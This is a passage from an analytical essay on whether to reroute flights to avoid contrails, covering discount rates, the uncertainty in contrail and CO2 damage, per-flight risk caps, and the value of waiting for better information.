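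They used three temperature paths: warming settles at 3 °C under current policies, settles at 2 °C if countries keep their pledges, or peaks at 1.8 °C and falls to 1.5 °C by 2100. Damage rises with the square of warming, so an extra fraction of a degree does more damage in a hotter world. Most of a contrail's warming is over before the hottest years, but CO2 emitted now will still be warming the planet then. A hotter path therefore raises the estimated damage from CO2 relative to that from contrails.

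For the discount rate r, they used the Ramsey rule,

r = ηg + δ.

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, about 1.9% a year in the model. The parameter η sets how much less an extra dollar is worth as people become richer, and δ is a further discount on people's welfare because they live later. The table gives the three combinations and their results. The dollar figures are for the 2 °C path and the higher of two damage estimates, while the ratios cover all three paths.

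| Discount rate | η | δ | Cost per tonne of CO2 | Cost per gigajoule of contrail heat, after efficacy | Contrail cost relative to CO2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, about 2% | 1 | 0.1% | $1,200 | $0.22 | 0.075 to 0.097 |
| Medium, about 2.4% | 1 | 0.5% | $510 | $0.16 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| High, about 4.3% | 1.45 | 1.5% | $93 | $0.10 to $0.11 | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Going from the low discount rate to the high one cuts the cost of CO2 by a factor of 13 but only halves the cost of contrail heat, because much of the damage from CO2 comes late. The high rate therefore makes contrails look more important relative to CO2.

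Discounting also involves a value judgement, though a more explicit one than choosing a time horizon does. Some philosophers and economists think δ should be close to zero, because people born later shouldn't count for less. The low case follows the economist Nicholas Stern, who used 0.1%, and the high case follows Nordhaus, who used 1.5%. The medium case comes from a survey of experts, which can't establish that their views are right.

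The two methods also give similar numbers. With the same contrail estimate, Johansson and colleagues got a GWP of 0.57 over 50 years, 0.33 over 100 and 0.094 over 500. A high discount rate therefore works much like a 50-year horizon, and a low one like a 500-year horizon. The experts' median view implies a ratio of about 0.15, less than half the 100-year GWP, so Johansson and colleagues conclude that the official 100-year metric overvalues contrails. However, Borella and colleagues cite research in which the 100-year GWP comes close to the economically best metric for meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. Part of the disagreement is about the aim, since maximising welfare over centuries gives more weight to distant damage than meeting a temperature limit does.

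### From 0.15 to a range of 0.02 to 2

In the central case, the world's contrails in 2019 trapped 420 billion gigajoules of heat after adjusting for efficacy. At $0.16 per gigajoule, they caused about $67 billion of damage. Aviation also emitted 885 million tonnes of CO2, which caused about $451 billion of damage at $510 per tonne. Dividing the contrail damage by the CO2 damage gives the ratio of 0.15.

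Changing the discount rate and temperature path moves the ratio between 0.075 and 0.57, a factor of nearly eight. The physics is more uncertain. The 90% range for the heat, which combines the uncertainty in forcing and efficacy, runs from 136 to 1,410 billion gigajoules, a factor of about ten. Combining the extremes of both gives ratios from about 0.02 to about 2. Johansson and colleagues used two estimates of the economic damage from 3 °C of warming, 2.1% and 6.7% of world output, but the choice hardly affects the ratio because it raises or lowers both costs together.

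### Which flights are worth rerouting?

Johansson and colleagues applied these social costs to each of their 477,923 North Atlantic flights. Because they assumed that rerouting always prevents the contrail and left out the price of the extra fuel, the break-even harm equals the fuel penalty.

They also asked what would happen if policymakers insisted on being 95% sure of a net benefit. They made 1,000 estimates per flight by combining ten versions of the weather with 100 random draws for forcing and efficacy. *Addressing Uncertainty and Rerouting Strategies in Aviation Climate Impact Assessments*, a conference abstract by Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2025), gives results for lower confidence levels. The ranges below come from the different social cost assumptions.

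| Requirement | Flights worth rerouting, 1% fuel penalty | Flights worth rerouting, 5% fuel penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit on the main estimate | 33% to 35% | 28% to 33% |
| At least 50% sure of a net benefit | 33% to 35% | 28% to 33% |
| At least 80% sure | 27% to 29% | 22% to 27% |
| At least 95% sure | 21% to 24% | 16% to 22% |

A hundredfold range in the ratio has little effect on the first row because few flights are near the threshold. In the main estimate, 62% of flights either leave no persistent contrail or have a net cooling effect, so rerouting them isn't worthwhile at any exchange rate. The other 38% have warming contrails, and for roughly nine in ten of these, the contrail does more than 1% as much damage as the CO2, often far more.

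Raising the fuel penalty from 1% to 5% has the same effect on the decision as cutting every estimate of contrail harm to a fifth. At the medium discount rate, this lowers the share of flights worth rerouting only from 34% to 30%. With a 5% penalty and the low discount rate, contrails count an eighth or a ninth as much against the extra fuel as in the central case with a 1% penalty, and 28% of flights are still worth rerouting. So with a 1% penalty, more than a quarter of these flights would be worth rerouting even if the worldwide ratio were 0.02.

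Requiring 95% confidence has a larger effect, because it is uncertain whether a particular flight makes a warming contrail at all. Each of the ten versions of the weather supplies a tenth of a flight's estimates, so if the contrail does not form in one of them, confidence can reach at most 90% and the flight is excluded. Johansson and colleagues call their method for individual flights crude, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

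### What the simplifications leave out

Adding the price of fuel, roughly $215 per tonne of CO2, makes the absolute size of the climate damage matter again. The lowest estimate of that damage, which combines the smaller damage estimate with the high discount rate, is $26 per tonne. At that estimate, fuel costs about eight times as much as the climate damage from burning it, and burning 1% more fuel to avoid a contrail is worthwhile only if the contrail would do more than about 9% as much harm as the flight's CO2.

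A worldwide programme could pay for itself even on the lowest estimate that Johansson and colleagues give for the damage from all contrails, $4.3 billion a year. *The Cost of Contrail Management* assumes that avoidance would remove 70% of contrail warming, which would be worth $3 billion, at a cost of about $780 million. The climate damage from the extra fuel would add about $70 million. The margin depends on the optimistic assumption that the world's airlines would burn 0.3% more fuel. If they burned 2% more, the fuel alone would cost $3.8 billion at 2019 prices, and the programme would lose money on this estimate.

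The assumption that rerouting always works is false, as the trial by Sankar and colleagues showed. Borella and colleagues examined a milder version of the problem by assuming that longer contrails are harder to avoid, so that rerouting removes 71% of a contrail's warming on average. The total benefit fell by about 45%, because the most harmful contrails tend to be long. The number of flights worth rerouting fell by only 1% to 3%, because removing part of a strongly warming contrail still prevents far more harm than the extra CO2 causes.

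A wrong forecast is worse than partial success because it can turn a benefit into net harm. *Can we achieve significant climate mitigation by optimising only for contrails?* (Smretschnig, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 4,112 simulated reroutings over Northern Europe. The team chose flights with large contrail warming from about 150,000 on 16 days in 2023. Each flight could change altitude once, with at most 2% more fuel and five more minutes in the air. The team used software to plan the new routes from forecasts made 9 to 21 hours before take-off, then judged them against a reconstruction of the actual weather.

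The rerouted flights burned 1.2% more fuel and caused 43.5% less contrail warming. About 15% of them did more harm than good once the extra CO2 was counted. The team attributes these failures to forecast error, which is probably right for most of them, since nearly 12% of the flights didn't reduce contrail warming at all. Some of the rest may have failed because the software planned the routes with an efficacy of 0.42, while the team evaluated them with 0.21. A rerouting that looked worthwhile in planning could therefore fail even with a perfect forecast.

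Smretschnig and colleagues also counted the climate effects of the nitrogen oxides (NOx) and water vapour that engines emit, which most studies of avoidance leave out. NOx warms the climate by forming ozone but partly offsets this by destroying methane, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Flying lower raised NOx emissions by 2.5%, but NOx does less harm at lower altitudes, so its warming effect rose by only 1.1%. Including these effects turned avoidance from a net benefit into a net harm for another 2% of flights.

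It also reduced the average climate benefit from 16.5% to 11.1%, but the saving per flight barely changed, from 25.8 to 25.2 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The percentage fell mainly because it is a share of the flights' total climate effect, which now included the large amount of NOx warming that they cause whether or not they reroute.

The NOx figures are the weakest part of Smretschnig and colleagues' work. A referee asked for major revisions, mainly because different versions of the NOx model give very different results. The coefficients in the version they used are smaller than the original ones by a factor of 11 for ozone and 35 for methane. If the extra NOx warming were ten times their estimate, or about 7 tonnes per flight, the average saving would still be more than 18 tonnes, but more individual flights would do net harm. On a 20-year horizon, their estimate of the saving rises from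 25 to 95 tonnes, so an airline paid by the tonne would care a great deal about the metric even where it doesn't affect the route.

### Which "best estimate"?

The expected-value rule uses the mean of the possible harms. People who offer a "best estimate" are often giving a different number, such as the most likely value or the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. These three numbers differ when the uncertainty is lopsided, as it usually is for a quantity that could be ten times larger than expected but can't fall far below zero.

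Suppose that the harm from a particular contrail has a median of 1% of the flight's CO2 harm, and that there is a 90% chance that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, fits this description. The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4, and the mean is

median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 1% × 2.7 = 2.7%.

If rerouting takes 2% more fuel and removes the whole contrail, an airline that goes by the median harm will keep its route, while one that goes by the mean will reroute. Rerouting is correct under the expected-value rule, even though there is a 69% chance that it will do more harm than good, because there is a small chance that the contrail is very harmful. The 5% chance that the harm exceeds 10% accounts for about 40% of the expected harm.

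The mean therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution that people know least about. If the 90% range were a factor of five in each direction instead of ten, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would fall to 1.6% and rerouting would no longer be worthwhile. Two analysts with the same median estimate can reach opposite decisions if they differ in how uncertain they are about it.

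Johansson and colleagues' main estimate has this problem. It starts from the most likely value for contrail forcing, 62 milliwatts per square metre, rather than the mean of their distribution, which is 91. Adjusting for efficacy reduces these figures to 26 and 38. Using the mean would raise the central social cost ratio from 0.15 to about 0.22. It would add few flights to the 34% worth rerouting, because few are near the threshold, but it would raise the estimated benefit of rerouting that 34% by nearly half.

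Because a few flights cause most of the damage, the mean damage across flights also exceeds the median. Among the contrail-forming flights that Borella and colleagues studied, the mean heat trapped per kilometre was more than three times the median. An airline that used its typical contrail to value a whole avoidance programme would therefore miss most of the benefit.

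## How sure must one be that a measure does more good than harm?

The expected-value rule can require an airline to reroute a flight even when rerouting will probably do net harm, as in the example where the chance of net harm is 69%. Many people would refuse to act on those odds. They may prefer that an airline reroute a flight only if the probability of net harm is below some limit, such as 5%. Johansson and colleagues' requirement of 95% confidence is a limit of this kind. Applying such a limit requires calculating the probability, which researchers have tried to do both for the whole fleet and for single flights.

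### The odds for a whole fleet

Prather, Gettelman and Penner proposed a fleet-wide method in *Trade-offs in aviation impacts on climate favour non-CO2 mitigation* (2025). They estimate the "global warming per activity" of contrails and of CO2, which is the warming each causes from a year of flying, added up over a chosen period. Because they state the uncertainty of both estimates, one can calculate how likely a cut in contrails is to offset 1% more CO2.

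Gierens (2026), in *Exchange rates, trade-offs and risks in mitigation options for aviation*, repeats the calculation with their numbers. Over 100 years, the median warming is 33 units for contrails (X) and 81 for CO2 (Y). Both quantities follow log-normal distributions, with geometric standard deviations of 1.55 for X and 1.16 for Y, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that X is within a factor of 1.55 of its median, and the same chance that Y is within a factor of 1.16 of its median.

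Emitting 1% more CO2 adds 0.01 × Y of warming, and cutting contrail forcing by N% removes 0.01 × N × X. The climate benefits if N × X > Y, or

X/Y > 1/N.

The logarithm of X/Y follows a bell curve centred on ln(33/81), or −0.90. If the errors in X and Y are independent, their standard deviations on the log scale add in quadrature:

√((ln 1.55)² + (ln 1.16)²) = √(0.438² + 0.148²) ≈ 0.46.

The probability of a net benefit is therefore Φ((ln N − 0.90)/0.46), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a 3% cut in contrails, z is 0.43 and the probability is 67%.

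Gierens's formula instead multiplies 1.55 by 1.16, which is equivalent to adding the two log standard deviations directly to get 0.59. That would be right only if the errors were perfectly opposed, so that contrails always did more harm than expected when CO2 did less. Gierens also tries normal distributions instead of log-normal ones. The table shows what each version implies for 1% more CO2.

| Cut in contrail forcing | Log-normal, added in quadrature | Log-normal, Gierens's formula | Normal |
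|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| 3% | 67% | 63% | 72% |
| 4% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 5% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| 73% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.1% |

Vasich (2025), in *Smarter flight decisions can cool the planet, UC Irvine study shows*, writes that a 3% to 5% contrail cut can outweigh 1% more CO2. A 3% cut fails to do so one time in three, so it is much less certain to succeed than a 5% cut. AIN's *Researchers Tackle Tradeoffs in Aviation’s Climate Impact* gives a 4% cut a 67% chance of success, but by these numbers that is the chance for a 3% cut.

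For a whole fleet, greater confidence in a net benefit does not require a much larger cut in contrail warming. A cut of about 2.5% gives even odds, 5.3% gives 95% confidence and 7.2% gives 99%. Simulated avoidance programmes achieve far larger cuts. *Climate protection solutions in aviation*, a comment from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that Prather and colleagues put the chance of a net benefit above 99% for avoidance on 85,000 simulated flight paths. These flight paths appear to come from the American Airlines simulation that removed 73% of contrail warming.

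That probability assumes the 73% cut is achieved. It accounts for uncertainty about how much contrails and CO2 warm the planet, but not for the chance that dispatchers decline the routes or that the humid air isn't where it was forecast. DLR noted that nobody had yet proved in real-world tests that airlines could avoid contrails, and the American Airlines trial has since shown how much can go wrong between the software proposing a route and an aircraft flying it.

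### What Gierens objects to

In the *Nature* commentary *Solving aviation's climate-action conundrum*, Voigt (2025) welcomed the method as one that "cuts through the uncertainties". Gierens, who works at the same institute, thinks the method is inadequate for its purpose.

Gierens's main objection is that both sides of the inequality contain uncertain quantities. If a measure removes ten units of contrail forcing for every unit of CO2 forcing it adds, finding N means converting these amounts into percentages of the total forcing from contrails and from CO2. Nobody knows those totals exactly, so N is uncertain too. Gierens drew 1,000 samples of the totals and found that an absolute ratio of ten to one usually corresponds to an N below 10, where the risk is higher. A 90% chance of success would require an absolute ratio of about 22 to one.

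Prather and Penner replied in the journal's public discussion that this counts the same uncertainty twice. They are right about the arithmetic. Suppose total contrail forcing is either 50 or 100 units. Removing ten units is a 20% cut in the first case, where each percentage point is worth half a unit, and a 10% cut in the second, where each is worth a whole unit. Gierens's samples vary the percentage without adjusting the value of a percentage point to match. Gierens accepts that the totals cancel when the inequality uses absolute changes, and recommends that form for this reason.

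The better form depends on what an airline knows. Gierens's version requires the absolute change in forcing. A referee objected that this change depends on humidity, ice crystals and much else that no operator controls, so treating it as known hides most of the uncertainty about contrails. Gierens replied that the change is easier to estimate than the total, because a model's errors partly cancel when one run is subtracted from another. Trials, however, measure percentages. A satellite can show that contrail length fell by 62% even if nobody knows how much warming contrails cause in total, and fuel records give the percentage of extra CO2. The version with percentages therefore seems more useful for judging a programme after a trial, though a 62% cut in length is not exactly a 62% cut in forcing.

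The assumed shape of the distributions is a more lasting problem. A log-normal distribution rules out the possibility that contrails cool the planet on average, while a normal one allows it. Gierens argues that there are too few independent climate models to justify either choice. In the middle of the table, the choice changes the chance of net harm by a few percentage points. In the last row, that chance is almost 1% with normal distributions, but less than one in a trillion with log-normal ones added in quadrature. Both are below a cap of 5%, but with a cap of 0.1% the result would depend on the choice of distribution, which Prather and Penner themselves describe as an example.

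Gierens also considers a much more uncertain case, using Bickel and colleagues' results on how much the surface warms per unit of forcing. On their best estimates, contrail forcing has to fall by 2.63 units to offset each added unit of CO2 forcing. A measure that removes three units exceeds that ratio, but Gierens gives it only about a 40% chance of helping, because the distribution for contrails is lopsided, with a median well below its mean. The measure therefore passes the expected-value rule but fails even a 50% cap on the chance of harm. At ten units to one, the chance of helping is about 80%.

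A working avoidance programme would have a ratio of benefit to harm far above ten to one. Lee and colleagues estimate contrail forcing at 57 milliwatts per square metre, and avoiding 73% of it would remove about 42. If aviation had burned 1% more fuel throughout its history, its CO2 forcing would be about 0.34 milliwatts higher, so the ratio is roughly 120 to one. Even Gierens's wide distribution then gives a more than 99% chance of net benefit. His criticism therefore weakens the method more than the conclusion Prather and colleagues drew from it.

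Gierens is also right that a dispatcher can't use these results to decide whether to reroute a particular flight. Global warming per activity is an average over a year of flights, day and night, in every kind of weather. An airline can be 99% sure that a programme helps and still have no idea whether a particular rerouting does. Prather and Penner replied that they had only speculated about such uses. Gierens recommended the approach of Borella and colleagues for single flights, which uses many versions of the weather forecast.

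### The odds for one flight

Borella and colleagues simulated 1,747 flights between four airports in western Europe and three that serve New York and Chicago, on 12 days spread over 2024. They combined 50 versions of each weather forecast with 71 settings of the contrail model CoCiP, which gave 3,550 estimates of what each rerouting would achieve. They define the risk of net harm as the share of those estimates in which the new route is worse for the climate than the old one. They compared three strategies:

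- In the "risk-unaware" strategy, the software takes a single forecast and the default settings of CoCiP. It finds the route with the lowest total cost of fuel, time and climate damage, pricing the damage at $10 per tonne of CO2-equivalent. The aircraft flies this route if the forecast shows any climate benefit.
- In the "risk-informed" strategy, the software proposes the same route and then tests it against all the estimates. If the risk of net harm exceeds the airline's limit, the aircraft keeps its ordinary route. This works as a veto.
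- In the "risk-optimised" strategy, the software finds a separate route for each of the 50 forecasts and tests every one of them. It discards those above the limit and picks the route with the highest average benefit from the rest.

Two of the flights show why a single forecast is not enough. Flight A left New York for London just before 1 a.m. UTC on 5 March. Its ordinary route would have formed a contrail equivalent to 128 tonnes of CO2. Descending below the humid layer would have used 1.0% more fuel and cut the flight's total climate effect by 125 tonnes. The benefit varies a good deal between forecasts but never disappears, so the estimated risk of doing more harm than good is 0%.

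In the single forecast, a northern detour looks even better for Flight B, from London to Newark on a December afternoon. It would save 151 tonnes and use only 0.3% more fuel. But in 21 of the 50 forecasts, the detour does net harm. Varying CoCiP's settings as well gives a 40.3% risk of net harm and an average saving of only about 25 tonnes. In the worst forecast, the detour does about 210 tonnes of harm. The extra fuel accounts for about a third of a tonne, so nearly all the harm must come from contrails, for example because the new route runs into humid air that the old one would have missed.

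The risk-unaware strategy reroutes both flights, while a 5% risk limit leaves flight B on its original route. A referee thought flight B was something of an outlier, and the figures support this. Among the 137 flights with a predicted saving above 100 tonnes, the average risk was 5%, and only nine had a risk above 30%.

Across all the flights, Borella and colleagues got the following results. The rounded savings follow from their percentages.

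| Strategy | Limit on risk | Uncertainties included | Flights rerouted | Average saving, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Change in saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-unaware | none | none when choosing | 672 | about 40,000 | |
| Veto | 5% | weather and CoCiP settings | 303 | 35,192 | −13% |
| Veto | 0% | weather and CoCiP settings | 164 | about 25,000 | −38% |
| Veto | 0% | weather only | 238 | 31,144 | −24% |
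| Search over 50 routes | 0% | weather only | 1,058 | 62,153 | +52% |

With a 5% limit, the airline cancels 55% of the reroutings and loses only 13% of the benefit. The 369 risky reroutings it cancels are mostly small adjustments that would have saved about 14 tonnes each on average, compared with 116 tonnes for each of those that remain. Strongly warming contrails tend to form in large humid regions, which appear in nearly every version of the forecast, though not always in the same place. The detour around such a region is long enough to avoid it in any of the forecast positions.

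Lowering the permitted risk of net harm from 5% to 0% gives up much larger savings, because it cancels another 139 reroutings that would have saved about 73 tonnes each.

A limit of zero also means that an airline could reroute more flights by investigating less. Borella and colleagues explain in *Response to Reviewer 1* (2026) that "0% risk" means only that none of their estimates showed harm. A single bad result among 3,550 rules out a rerouting, so the more possibilities an airline checks, the fewer flights it can reroute. In the table, 238 flights passed when the team considered only the weather, and 164 passed when it also varied the settings of CoCiP, though nothing about the flights had changed.

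We also don't know whether a stated risk of 5% is accurate. If it is, about one in twenty reroutings with that score should turn out to be harmful. A referee pointed out that even if every forecast shows a benefit, the weather could turn out differently. Borella and colleagues agreed that they could not yet check the stated risks, because there are so few observations of the warming from single contrails.

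### Looking for a better route

The extra 52% in the last row of the table comes from looking at 50 routes instead of one. The airline also applied a limit on risk, but that can't have produced the gain, because once the software has its list of routes, discarding some of them can only lower the best average saving or leave it the same. The row is therefore not evidence that accepting less risk can bring more benefit.

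The search helps because a route that is ideal for one forecast is often poor in the others. On flight A, some candidates passed just outside the humid region and used very little extra fuel, but they ran into the region if it was slightly away from its forecast position. The candidate with the highest average benefit kept further away. On flight B, the 50 routes fell into three groups, passing north of the region, south of it, or underneath. Some had both the highest average benefit and a risk below 5%, so the search can reroute flight B, which the veto would have left on its original route.

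The same problem affects the predictions. The 672 risk-unaware reroutings appear to save 49,141 tonnes in the single forecast used to choose them, but about a fifth less when averaged over all the estimates. A drop is to be expected when software picks a route because it looks good in one forecast, since some of the apparent benefit is luck.

At a zero limit, the search saves twice as much as the veto and uses slightly less extra fuel than the risk-unaware strategy, 91 tonnes against 99. The comparison covers only uncertainty in the weather, though Borella and colleagues say that including the settings of CoCiP does not change the qualitative result. They also judged the 50 routes with the same 50 forecasts that had produced them, which probably overstates the benefits of the selected routes slightly. The airline needs much more computing power or new planning software, and it has to reroute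 1,058 flights, more than six in ten. Dispatchers might object to that many changes, since those in the American Airlines trial declined most of the plans to avoid contrails. Borella and Boucher, two of the four researchers, founded a consulting company that works on reducing aviation's climate impact.

A cap on risk tests one proposal against doing nothing. If the proposal fails, it makes sense to ask for another before considering giving up.

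### What a cap leaves out

A cap limits how often a measure does net harm, but not how much harm it does. For example, a 5% cap would rule out a rerouting with a 94% chance of saving 100 tonnes and a 6% chance of adding 1 tonne. It would allow one with a 96% chance of saving 10 tonnes and a 4% chance of adding 1,000, although that rerouting adds about 30 tonnes on average.

For contrails, the losses are usually much smaller than the gains. According to *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance*, the warming from the extra CO2 is about a hundred times smaller than the expected reduction in contrail warming. On flight A, the detour adds about 1.5 tonnes of CO2 and is expected to avoid contrail warming equivalent to 126 tonnes. If failure would only waste the fuel, the detour would be worth flying with a success rate of just over 1%, whereas a rule that capped the chance of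 failure at 5% would require a success rate of at least 95%.

Transport & Environment's *How to scale up contrail avoidance* (2026) makes a similar argument for acting now. The campaign group says that if contrail models were systematically wrong, the result would be "at worst a small increase in CO₂" from unnecessary detours. That is true of a detour around a contrail that would never have formed, but not of flight B, where the detour might cause a large contrail. Transport & Environment could reply that such cases are rare and outweighed by the benefits elsewhere. That is probably correct, but it concerns the average outcome rather than the worst case.

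Capping the risk of harm on each flight also gives up benefits that are nearly certain for the fleet. If 100 reroutings each had a 90% chance of saving 20 tonnes and a 10% chance of adding 10, a 5% cap would reject all of them. Together they would save 1,700 tonnes on average. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 90 tonnes, so the chance of the whole set doing net harm would be practically zero. Borella and colleagues acknowledge that a risk on one flight may be acceptable if the fleet benefits on average.

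Errors that all flights share do not average out in this way, so a cap makes more sense for them. But Borella and colleagues' estimate of risk leaves out the main shared errors and mostly covers those that do average out. An airline worried about doing net harm would do better to apply its cap to the whole programme, including the shared errors, and choose individual flights by their average benefit.

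The cap is also one-sided, because it is applied only to the detour. If rerouting flight B has a 40.3% chance of being the worse choice, then keeping to the ordinary route has a 59.7% chance. Yet any cap below 40% rules out the detour, while the ordinary route is never tested. The airline's own engines make the contrail, so the airline causes warming whichever route it chooses. This makes it hard to defend the one-sided cap by arguing that causing harm is worse than allowing it, as people often judge when they blame a doctor more for giving a harmful drug than for withholding a helpful one.

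Rerouting changes who suffers, because it reduces warming over the next few years but adds a little CO2 that will last for centuries. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes a related dispute about carbon offsets. In its account, Luke Elson holds that moving harms or risks around is not unjust so long as the total does not rise. Mintz-Woo answers that the delay between an emission and its offset can itself increase the risks. By Elson's standard, a rerouting that lowers total harm is acceptable. Someone who thinks that people in later centuries have a special complaint may disagree, but a cap on the risk of net harm would not help those people, because they get extra CO2 from every rerouting, even one with no risk of net harm.

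### Why an airline might start with one anyway

Borella and colleagues recommend strict limits mainly for the early years, when airlines are still introducing avoidance and may want to limit the risk of each rerouting. This is reasonable even for someone who cares only about the average effect, because an early failure can do harm beyond the warming it causes. In GreenAir News, the climate scientists Keith Shine and David Lee warned that premature avoidance could increase aviation's climate impact and that there was no robust way to verify its effect. While such doubts persist, a well-publicised detour that increased warming could discredit contrail avoidance altogether.

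A 5% limit keeps 87% of the benefit, so it is worth having if it makes the programme about 15% more likely to survive, for instance by raising the chance from 80% to 92%. That seems possible. A 0% limit keeps only 62% of the benefit, so it would have to raise the chance much more, for instance from 60% to about 97%. Nobody has measured how failed reroutings affect the trust of pilots, regulators or the public, but it is hard to believe that lowering the limit from 5% to 0% would make that much difference.

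Fewer reroutings also mean less work for dispatchers and air traffic controllers, which matters most in crowded airspace. *Contrail, or not contrail, that is the question* (Sun and Olive, 2025) studied about 14,000 flights over Europe on a day chosen for its humid air, and found that around 5,000 formed persistent contrails. Controllers could not easily move all of those. Where many contrails overlap, removing a few may not reduce the warming in proportion, and Borella and colleagues suggest that leaving such a region alone might sometimes be better. An airline that can drop more than half of its reroutings while losing 13% of the benefit has a good reason to do so, whatever its attitude to risk. It could get much the same result by ranking flights by their average benefit and rerouting only those at the top.

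Somebody also has to set the limit on acceptable uncertainty. *Insights and innovations to mitigate aviation climate impact by 2030*, a conference report, asks what level of scientific uncertainty is acceptable and who should decide. Borella and colleagues suggest that airlines could set the limit as a matter of policy. But the airline pays for the extra fuel, and it could use a very strict limit to justify not buying any.

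### Two meanings of "no regret"

People on both sides of this debate call their preferred policy "no regret", but they mean different things by it. Borella and colleagues mean a policy that accepts as little risk as possible on each flight, because they assume that doing nothing is better than damaging the climate by mistake. Others mean a measure that brings a net benefit under every plausible assumption about the science, such as the efficacy of contrails, and about values, such as the weight given to the distant future.

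A programme can pass the second test even if many of its flights fail the first. Borella and colleagues calculate that if the efficacy were 0.10 instead of 0.42, the average benefit of their 5% strategy would fall by about 80%, but the number of flights worth rerouting would change much less. The programme would still help, even though some of its reroutings would do harm.

The stated risk of net harm can also be too low. Suppose all 3,550 estimates for a flight show about 3 tonnes of avoided contrail warming for 1.5 tonnes of extra CO2, so the stated risk is 0%. All of these estimates assume an efficacy of 0.37. If the efficacy were 0.10, the avoided warming would be only about 0.8 tonnes, and rerouting would do net harm in every estimate.

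Decision theorists use "regret" in a third sense, for the gap between how a choice turned out and how the best option would have turned out. Staying on the ordinary route can also cause this kind of regret, so minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, does not automatically favour doing nothing. On flight A, an airline that kept to the ordinary route would miss a saving of about 125 tonnes if the forecast was right. If it took the detour and neither route had humid air, it would have emitted 1.5 tonnes of CO2 with no benefit.

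## Is it better to wait for more evidence?

An airline that is unsure whether to reroute can also put off the decision. Humidity forecasts may improve and climate models may agree more closely, so a later choice should be better. But flights will keep making contrails in the meantime.

### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a company can buy equipment for $80 million that lasts ten years. The equipment has a 50% chance of preventing $20 million of harm a year and a 50% chance of preventing none. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is $100 million, so buying now is worth $20 million on average.

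If the company could learn the truth today, it would buy only in the good case, for an expected gain of ½ × ($200 million − $80 million) = $60 million. The extra $40 million is the value of information, the most the company should pay to learn the truth before deciding.

Learning usually takes time. If it takes a year, a company that waits loses the first year's benefit and expects to gain ½ × ($180 million − $80 million) = $50 million. That is still $30 million better than buying the equipment now. Waiting saves the company $40 million on average, because half the time it never buys the equipment, but also allows an average of $10 million of harm that the equipment would have prevented.

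Information has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose a study gives the right answer 60% of the time. Even after a discouraging result, the expected benefit would be $80 million, which is no less than the cost. The company might as well buy regardless of the result, so the study is worth nothing. A study that is right 80% of the time would be worth $20 million if the company could get the result immediately.

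Now suppose the company can rent the equipment for $8 million a year and stop at any time. If it starts immediately, it expects to gain $2 million in the first year. It then continues only in the good case, which is worth another $54 million on average, for a total of $56 million. If it waits a year, it expects only the $54 million. Starting immediately is now better than waiting, although the uncertainty and the ten-year cost are the same as before.

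### Keeping the forest

Economists first worked this out for land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible developments, such as clearing a forest. They showed that if people will later learn more about the value of what they would destroy, the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits is too favourable to destroying it now, even for a society that does not mind risk.

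In an example from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, a promise to preserve a forest for ever yields 320 if its species turn out to be valuable and 60 if they do not. An owner who keeps the forest for now can still turn it into farmland after bad news, which raises the lower figure to 140. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to wait and learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's option value can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

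Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how people's first choice changes when they expect to learn more before the second. When the choice is all-or-nothing, an irreversible step leaves nothing to decide later, so the prospect of learning more doesn't change its value. That prospect can raise the value of a flexible step but never lower it, so it never makes the irreversible step more attractive.

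When people can choose how much to do, the answer depends on the problem. Let J(x, π) be the best result a person can expect after choosing an amount x and later coming to hold beliefs π. Better information spreads out the beliefs the person might later hold without changing the average belief, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average. The best x therefore rises with better information if ∂J/∂x is convex in π, and falls if it is concave. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. Epstein found that a planner who expects to learn more should pave less farmland, but that the effect on how much a person should save or a firm should invest was ambiguous.

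### Does the prospect of learning justify more prevention today?

Pollution that builds up is harder to analyse than a forest, because today's emissions add directly to tomorrow's harm as well as limiting tomorrow's choices. In the model of Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, society consumes an amount c₁ of a possibly harmful good now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful in the second period, and each unit does an unknown amount of harm, x. Society chooses c₁, learns something about x, and then chooses c₂, so as to maximise

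u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))],

where u and v measure welfare in the two periods.

Expecting to learn has two opposite effects on consumption today, c₁. Society will make better use of the good once it knows more, so it expects to be better off later and has less reason to limit consumption now. But it will also consume much more after reassuring news than after alarming news. This makes its future exposure to the harm more variable, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today.

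Gollier and colleagues showed that the second effect can win only if

P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

A is risk aversion, or how strongly someone dislikes risk, and P is prudence, or how strongly a risky future makes them want to save. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the harm can take only two values, or if v belongs to a family that includes most of the welfare functions economists use. For the most common of these, v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1.

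Many estimates of γ are higher than that. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, uses financial data to put it between 2 and 5 for society as a whole. In standard models, γ equals η in the Ramsey rule, for which Johansson and colleagues used 1 and 1.45. The prospect of learning more doesn't change the best amount of prevention today if γ is 1, and lowers it slightly if γ is higher.

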